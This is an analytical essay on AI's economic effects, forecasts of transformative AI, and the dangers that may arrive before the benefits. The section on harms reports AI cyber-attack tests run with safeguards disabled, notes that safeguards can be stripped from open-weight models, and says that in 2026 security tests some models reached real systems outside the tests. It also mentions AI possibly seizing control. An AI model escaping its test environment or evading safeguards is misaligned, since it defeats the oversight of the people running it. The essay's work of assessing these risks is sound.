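AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, shows both the gain and the limit. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, notes that by 2020 scientists had worked out about 170,000 protein structures in 50 years of laboratory work, while AI has now predicted more than 200 million. The predictions make it much easier to choose which proteins are worth making, but scientists still have to make them and see what they do.

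Bottlenecks explain much of the difference between mathematics and medicine, as Benjamin Jones's model of research predicts, but AI is also more skilled where answers are easy to check. This is clearest in AI research, where agents still choose experiments badly even though the work takes place almost entirely on computers. Faster laboratories would speed up medicine even with today's AI, but AI research also needs AI with better judgement.

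### The wider economy

The effect on the economy has been small so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money went on imports, which don't add to US output. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Both figures measure the effects of investing in AI, which would occur even if nobody found the AI useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

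AI has had a smaller economic effect than its test scores would suggest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) noted in February that models had matched experts on GDPval, a test made up of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic impact remained "muted". One of Epoch's researchers then gave AI agents a real task from work, publishing a finished article online, which takes the researcher about two hours, mostly spent copying and formatting. One agent couldn't copy the text properly, and another copied it but made up the footnotes. Agents have improved since, but the researcher also argued more broadly that once AI takes over a task, something else in the job holds people back.

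The evidence on jobs is mixed. Oettl cites a Federal Reserve study which finds that the US has about 500,000 fewer coders than it would have if earlier trends had continued, though the number of coders has not fallen. Chen and Stratton find no detectable effect on total employment at firms that adopted coding agents, and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

If AI has mostly changed software, which is only about 2% of the US economy, its effect on GDP should be small. Even if every software firm produced 12% more, the largest increase consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, GDP would rise by only about 0.2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. More useful software might also make other industries more productive, but national figures show little sign of this so far. The clearest effect outside software development may be in computer security, where Anthropic says finding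 flaws is now easier than fixing them.

### What each view expected

The weakest-link view predicted roughly this pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth barely rises for decades. The view also correctly implied that faster coding would make other work, such as review, the bottleneck.

However, the critical-capability view didn't predict fast economic growth by 2026 either. Its proponents expect it only after AI has automated all or most AI research. Even in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the acceleration begins only with a superhuman coder. Today's agents still need help with many coding tasks. In the first half of 2026, people at OpenAI had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

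Slow growth therefore fits both views. The evidence from inside the AI companies is more informative, and it counts against the strongest version of each. If Kwa is even roughly right, researchers at Anthropic produce more than twice as much as before, even though people still choose the problems and judge the results. This is hard to reconcile with Clancy's claim that invention doesn't accelerate at all until AI can do all of it. But producing eight times as much code has probably less than doubled the pace of progress, so coding alone isn't the pivotal capability.

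A better test will come when AI can also choose and interpret experiments well. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system worked and the pace of AI progress still didn't double, the likely reason would be a shortage of chips or some other bottleneck, and this would be strong evidence against the critical-capability view. If progress became several times as fast, the weakest-link view could still be right about the economy, but its defenders would have to show that nursing, construction and other physical work remained hard to automate even with much better AI.

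## Can AI do great harm before it can do every job?

Weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may even bring the dangers forward. Producing something valuable requires every link in the chain to hold, so someone can ruin the result by breaking just one. An AI that excels at software but can't do any other job might therefore be enough to cause a disaster.

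Jones's simulations with Tonetti showed growth taking decades to speed up, which Jones at first found reassuring about AI's dangers too. According to the summary of the webinar they gave at Princeton (2026), explosive growth may be 75 years away, so humanity may have time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks. But in a June podcast that McDowell (2026) introduces, Jones explains that an AI could help someone attack the electricity grid before machines can do everything else. Jones is now "probably more worried than I was a year ago", partly because of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models.

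### Building a chain and breaking it

Imagine a product that takes ten steps to make. If no step can replace another, speeding up nine of them adds nothing to output, but disabling any one of them stops it. Jones and Tonetti's production function is more forgiving, because doing more of some tasks partly makes up for a shortage of another. But even at their preferred σ of 0.3, with ten equally important tasks, breaking one task costs far more than improving it gains:

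| What happens | Total output |
|---|---|
| Nine tasks become unlimited | 2.7 times as large |
| One task becomes unlimited | up 5% |
| One task doubles | up 4% |
| One task falls by half | down 14% |
| One task falls by 90% | down 74% |
| One task stops | zero |

If σ were 2, so that tasks could easily replace one another, losing one of the ten completely would cut output by only 19%. The low σ that slows growth also makes the economy fragile. The weakest-link view of growth is therefore compatible with the critical-capability view of danger, and even gives some reason to accept that a single ability, such as hacking, is enough to do great harm.

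Right after an attack, firms also have no time to redesign production, so they have only the suppliers and procedures they already use.

The formula also exaggerates the danger by treating the economy as a single chain and ignoring repairs. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks, though nobody has reported that the attackers used AI. In *The AI threat is real*, Bowley puts the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, the most for any cyber incident in British history. That is less than 0.1% of the UK's annual output. Other carmakers kept working, and Jaguar Land Rover recovered. To cause a disaster on the scale Jones has in mind, an attacker would have to break something that many chains depend on and that takes a long time to repair, such as the electricity grid or the financial system.

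### Attacks that need only a computer

Recent tests suggest that AI can already do much of what such an attack would require. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute has built. Its designers planned for likely threats, reviewed the security and did not deliberately leave a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

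The conditions favoured the AI. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally block such requests, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore show what the models can do when nobody resists, but they don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

Turning off the safeguards may be the least important of these conditions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, and in 2025 such models trailed the best ones by only 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's own evaluations. The institute found a narrower gap in 2026, but it warns that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

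Attacks are also chains of steps, which may explain why success came so suddenly. An earlier test network required 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the AI Security Institute found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A modest gain in reliability at each step can make a rare success the usual result. If a model has one try at each of 32 steps and succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack only 3% of the time. With 99% reliability at each step, that rises to 72%.

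Automating all of these steps is also easier than automating all the steps in most jobs, because the AI can often tell at once whether a step has worked, as it can with easily checked software.

Real software and hardware are still harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in them. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% in each of the first three categories.

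Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A model could do either without being able to do any other job, so OpenAI's definition of danger is a critical-capability test.

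Outside the tests, the signs are more recent and less dramatic. A narrow ability has had a real effect, though one far from a catastrophe. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, observed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but organisations that had taken basic precautions were still much safer.

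Some of the harm may not require a malicious person. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means.

### When a harmful project needs hands

Many harmful projects need physical work as well as computing, and failure at a single step can stop them. The best evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and half to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks.

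Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it.

AI did seem to help people get further. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is roughly what the weakest-link view would predict, since AI helped people start and make progress, but final success also depended on skills that AI couldn't easily give them. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource, perhaps because people learn practical skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. The AI models also made mistakes that novices couldn't recognise.

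The trial can't rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models are also more than a year old, and experienced biologists might get much more out of them. But the trial was easier than a real project in one respect, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and each of these steps could fail.

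The asymmetry between building and breaking therefore holds only if the attacker can complete the attack. How early AI becomes dangerous depends on which steps an attack requires. If all of them can be done on a computer, the danger can come long before AI can do most jobs. If some require manual skill or scarce materials, the danger may come later, or AI may mainly help people who already have those skills.

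Many attempts can partly make up for a low chance of success. Jones points out that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few parties control them, and asks what would happen if eight billion people each had a red button. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But attempts often aren't independent, and if most people fail at the same difficult step, a hundred attempts may do little better than ten. Software attacks are more worrying because one person can run many of them cheaply and copy whatever works.

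Jones also worries about AI that acts against people on its own, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how we could keep power forever over entities more powerful than us. Such an AI could do great harm long before it could run its own mines and factories. But knowing how many jobs it can do doesn't help much in predicting whether it would try to harm people.

### What defenders gain

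Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and they are already fixing many more than before. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

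However, defence has weak links too. A fix protects an organisation only once it is installed, and a hospital can't always shut down its computers to install one. Defenders have to close every serious gap without interrupting their work, because an attacker needs only one that is still open. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes, says that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If so, Jones's asymmetry applies within computer security, where AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up fixing them.

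Defenders have a similar advantage against long attacks. An attacker may need dozens of steps to work, and a defender who notices one can sometimes stop the rest. This is why it matters so much that the Zero Energy test had no security team. A version with active defenders would better show how close AI is to causing serious damage in practice.

Resilience also weakens the asymmetry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to resemble earlier technologies, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In the production model, a backup substitutes for a broken link. In one of Jones's examples, an attacker sets every balance at a bank to zero. If the bank has a recent copy of its records that the attacker can't reach, the attack causes an expensive interruption instead of a financial disaster.

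AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers if it finds and fixes most of the flaws in important software. The greatest danger may come before then, while AI can find old flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Benefits and dangers on different dates

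In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, by contrast, economic growth barely speeds up for decades. Both forecasts could be right, since AI might transform computer security in the 2020s and the economy decades later. AI's harms and benefits may therefore become "transformative" at different times.

The newsletter Future Economist's summary of Jones's position, "delayed benefits, immediate harms", is too simple. Some benefits, such as mathematical proofs, come early because, like some harms, they depend on only a few tasks that AI does well. Other harms, such as those that need skilled laboratory work, may take much longer than hacking.

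The dates may also affect each other. A serious attack could delay the benefits by damaging the infrastructure that AI runs on or by leading governments to restrict AI. Automated AI research could bring both the benefits and the dangers sooner, and could speed up the dangers more, because the resulting systems would become better hackers before anyone had built the robots to do physical work.

If the dangers come first, people will have to pay for protection before AI has made them much richer. In the slides for the May 2026 talk, Jones estimates that the spending would still be worthwhile. US policy commonly values preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP each year for 20 years. The calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk, which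 nobody can promise. Jones also suggests that a much smaller sum, about $100 billion or a third of one percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

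## Does either view give transformative AI an arrival date?

Forecasts of transformative AI usually treat its arrival as an event with a clear date, like the first Moon landing. The landing was easy to define, everyone watching recognised it, and it plainly mattered. The industrial revolution mattered far more, but historians still disagree about when it started, and the people living through it could not have named the year. Whether the Moon landing comparison makes sense for AI depends on whether anyone can say in advance what would count as arrival, whether people could tell when it had happened, and whether much would change as a result.

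### The date of the last task

Under the strict weakest-link view, AI becomes transformative on the day machines can do the last task. This defines the date clearly, without a chosen threshold or an estimate of σ.

But that day may never come. Machines eventually do every task in only one of the futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate. Machines' share of income ends up at 100% in that future, but falls to zero if people keep some of the tasks forever. Yet if AI continues the historical pattern, growth is practically the same in either case for about 75 years, so an economist in 2090 could have decades of data on AI and still not know whether machines will ever do every task.

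The last task to be automated may also be trivial. Spectators might always want human athletes, and defendants might always want human jurors. Forecasters usually exclude work in which being human is an advantage, but then someone has to decide which work qualifies. Jury service clearly does, but people would disagree for years about therapy and kindergarten teaching.

The milder weakest-link view requires AI to do nearly all tasks, so transformative AI could arrive before the last task is automated. Some other sign would have to mark its arrival, and economists would probably look for faster growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If growth in a typical year differs from its trend by two percentage points, it would take about 64 years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend was 2.5% and not 2%. If growth jumped to 10%, a year or two would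 be enough. People could therefore date an abrupt transformation soon after it began, but might recognise a gradual one only decades later.

### The same capabilities, four different dates

An invented example shows how much the date depends on σ. Suppose that an economy has five tasks, each with a fifth of total spending. AI takes over one task at the start of 2026, and the others at the start of 2027, 2028, 2032 and 2045. Each time, the output of that task becomes unlimited. AI counts as transformative once total output is 75% higher than it would have been without AI. (The comparison has to be with an economy without AI, because ordinary growth of 2% a year raises output by 75% in about 28 years.)

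The formula for the gain from automating a given share of spending then gives these results:

| Tasks automated | Output at σ = 0.1 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (2026) | 1.03 times | 1.10 times | 1.25 times | infinite |
| Two (2027) | 1.06 times | 1.24 times | 1.67 times | infinite |
| Three (2028) | 1.11 times | 1.48 times | 2.5 times | infinite |
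| Four (2032) | 1.20 times | 1.99 times | 5 times | infinite |
| All five (2045) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| **AI becomes transformative in** | **2045** | **2032** | **2028** | **2026** |

AI has the same abilities in every column, but the date varies by 19 years. Even the published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7, would put the date anywhere from 2027 to 2032.

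The choice of threshold can matter just as much. At σ = 0.3, output in 2032 is 99.3% higher than it would have been. That is enough if transformative AI is defined as a 75% gain, but it falls less than 1% short of a doubling, which would take another 13 years.

It would be hard to work out σ from the early gains. Automating the first task raises output by 25% at σ = 0.5 and only 3% at σ = 0.1, but in a real economy a small gain could also mean that firms were slow to adopt AI or that AI wasn't yet very good at the task.

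The example also assumes that the years in which AI learns each task are fixed, which the critical-capability view disputes. Suppose that the task automated in 2026 is AI research, and that this cuts every later wait to a tenth. AI then takes over the last task in late 2027 instead of 2045, so it becomes transformative in 2026 or 2027 whatever the value of σ. If automated research only halves the waits, the possible dates still run from 2026 to 2035, depending on σ. The larger the acceleration people expect, the less σ matters to the arrival date.

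### What the forecasters were asked

Real forecasts also depend heavily on the definition, and sometimes on differences in wording that shouldn't matter. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

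This 69-year gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The researchers' forecasts also had a gap of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Trying to think of such a job may explain part of the gap, because it leaves people with a weak link in mind. The form of the answer also mattered. The result was 17 years away when researchers named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every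 task, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to consider only what would be feasible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mistakenly describe the 2116 forecast as also requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

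Many of the AI researchers expected a delay between machines becoming able to do everything and the world being transformed. The median answer gave only a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster two years after machines reached that point, and an 80% chance that it would be after 30 years.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with broadly human-level abilities. It used a different definition, under which the system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would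 agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, thought it equally likely to come before or after 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, put that midpoint at 2047. The experts' two answers together imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

This definition leaves out all physical jobs and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in the remaining jobs. In those respects it is much easier to meet than the "every task" definition of 2023, though it compares AI with better workers. Yet the experts' date for it is three years later. The two surveys asked different people, but if definitions explained most of the disagreement, the easier target should have had the earlier date.

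Forecasters can also give dates decades apart for nearly the same thing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement about AI timelines, but that people with similar training still reach very different answers from the same data.

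Some evidence suggests that the survey dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. For example, the median expert in the April and May 2026 panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Still, underestimating software skills over a few months is only weak evidence that forecasts about all office work in 2050 are wrong.

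### How an average hides a weak link

The "all tasks" definition is clear even when AI's abilities are uneven, because machines either can do every task or they can't. But unevenness makes any estimate of when AI will meet it unreliable. An AI that does 95% of tasks might need one more year to learn the rest, or fifty, and the 95% figure doesn't show which. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may stay exceptional in some areas and poor in others.

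In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to turn such a profile into a score. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

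Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A model with that zero and perfect marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% and still not be AGI. In this framework, one weak ability is enough to keep a model from being AGI, but the total score doesn't reflect that because it is a simple average, in which better mathematics makes up for missing memory.

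Suppose the score instead combined abilities the way the production function combines tasks at σ = 0.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide all the progress between them. If GPT-5's mark for storing memories then rose from zero to one out of ten, its total would jump from zero to 37%, while the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%. Extrapolating the average would suggest a smooth approach to 100%, with no sign that storing memories is an obstacle. The other score would give forecasters almost no trend to extrapolate.

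Poor memory may well limit AI in real jobs too. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra attributes agents' failures on long, open-ended projects partly to poor long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job. But firms might work around this, for example by having agents keep good notes, and AI could then transform office work with a score of 90%. It could also reach 100% without transforming nursing or construction, because the tests leave out physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI rather than AI's effect on the economy, and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

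A similar problem arises when the target is defined narrowly enough for everyone to recognise it. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need criteria that someone can check, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, a narrower target is usually easier to hit. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033, but its criteria are less demanding than many people's idea of AGI. People will therefore be able to agree on when the criteria were met and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

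### What would happen if the people left

The critical-capability view sets an earlier date, when AI can do AI research without people. That date matters a great deal if the view is right, but nothing visible has to happen on it. In the growth models, an economy just past the threshold for explosive growth looks almost the same as one just short of it. Inside an AI company, people might find over several months that they were contributing less.

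Cotra tries to make the threshold more precise by asking how much output would fall if all the people left. In farming the answer is still 100%, as a post at Planned Obsolescence explains, because the tractors would just sit there. (Removing the machines would also cost well over 90% of the harvest. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements.) Cotra then defines three milestones that any sector might pass:

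- **Adequacy:** machines can make at least some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed the sector up, as it already does in chess.

The three milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy give six dates instead of one when applied to both AI research and AI production. Cotra's test for fully automated AI research is whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, which is somewhat beyond parity. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

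AI could easily reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. Cotra suspects that today's agents would get stuck within weeks but wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. A company could find out by giving a group of agents some chips, leaving them to work without human help for a few months and checking whether they were still making progress. The test would be fairly cheap, but success with a few chips wouldn't prove that agents could manage the largest training runs.

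Parity is harder to test, because a company would have to work first without its AI and then without its researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group defines similar milestones by which of the two a company would rather give up. Its "automated coder", for example, is an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant firing its human software engineers. No company has to make this choice, so the forecasters have to infer the date indirectly. They used to rely on the length of coding task that AI can complete, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers.

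The 25% test requires measuring the pace of research accurately, and the best attempt so far shows how difficult that is. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, on an index that combines many tests. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8 times, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A 25% loss would reduce 1.9 to about 1.4, well inside that wider range. Using the same tests before and after the staff left would remove some of the uncertainty, but telling whether the company had lost 10% of its pace or 40% might still take a long time.

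AI's contribution to the acceleration is even harder to estimate. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed came from AI by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version of its study omits the evidence for this. Most of the tests also have clear goals and easily checked answers. AI is strongest on such tasks, so progress in research judgement may have sped up less.

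This one study moved a prominent forecast by more than a year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. It also gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The whole group now thinks such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is close agreement for this subject, but most of them rely on METR's estimate or on AI companies' own figures.

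Supremacy would be the easiest of Cotra's milestones to recognise, because a company would notice that its human researchers were hindering the work. But by then AI would have passed adequacy and parity, and on the critical-capability view the acceleration would already be well under way.

### AI that could survive without people

Cotra proposes a date with larger consequences, the arrival of a completely self-sufficient AI population that could keep running and copying itself if every person died. This milestone, the subject of the debate with Lee, again applies the strict weakest-link test, but only to the tasks that AI itself depends on. Machines wouldn't need to be able to serve on juries to meet it, but a single mine worker whom they couldn't replace would delay the date.

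Cotra prefers this definition to "AGI" because people disagree too much about what "AGI" means to argue about it usefully. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the writer Dean Ball has argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met that definition. Cotra disagreed, noting that the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. Forecasts of AGI mean little when people can't agree on whether it has already arrived. The new definition at least brings out a real disagreement, because few of those who think AGI is already here would say that AI could outlive humanity, and many would find it absurd to expect this within ten years, as Cotra does.

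Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still ran the power plants, an AI capable of running them might not keep running without those people for long enough to build the robots it needed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, and expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. Someone who expects mines and utilities to take decades to automate would give a much later date for the same AI.

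Nobody can run the full test, but companies could run parts of it by leaving a data centre, a mine or a chip factory without people for six months and recording what broke. Even if every site kept running, the full test could still fail, because the sites might all depend on the same repair firm or supplier of spare parts. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and nobody can say how replaceable the few remaining workers are. It is much easier to be sure that the date has not arrived, because nobody would seriously claim that today's chip industry could run without people.

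The date when AI becomes self-sufficient would matter particularly for the risk of human extinction, because AI that killed everyone before then would also end its own existence. But Cotra thinks AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, so a government that waited for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions could act far too late.

### Which decisions need a date

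Most decisions don't depend on a single date for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Security agencies need to act on the earliest date, because a hacking system can do damage before anyone sells it. Governments can rely more on what is happening to jobs when they plan training and unemployment programmes.

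Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments plan by choosing observable events that would make them reconsider their assumptions. Two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These events are easier to watch for than transformative AI, but they also need careful definitions. AI can already complete many software projects of that length if the results are easy to check, and whether it has automated half of AI research depends on how much coding counts compared with choosing research questions.
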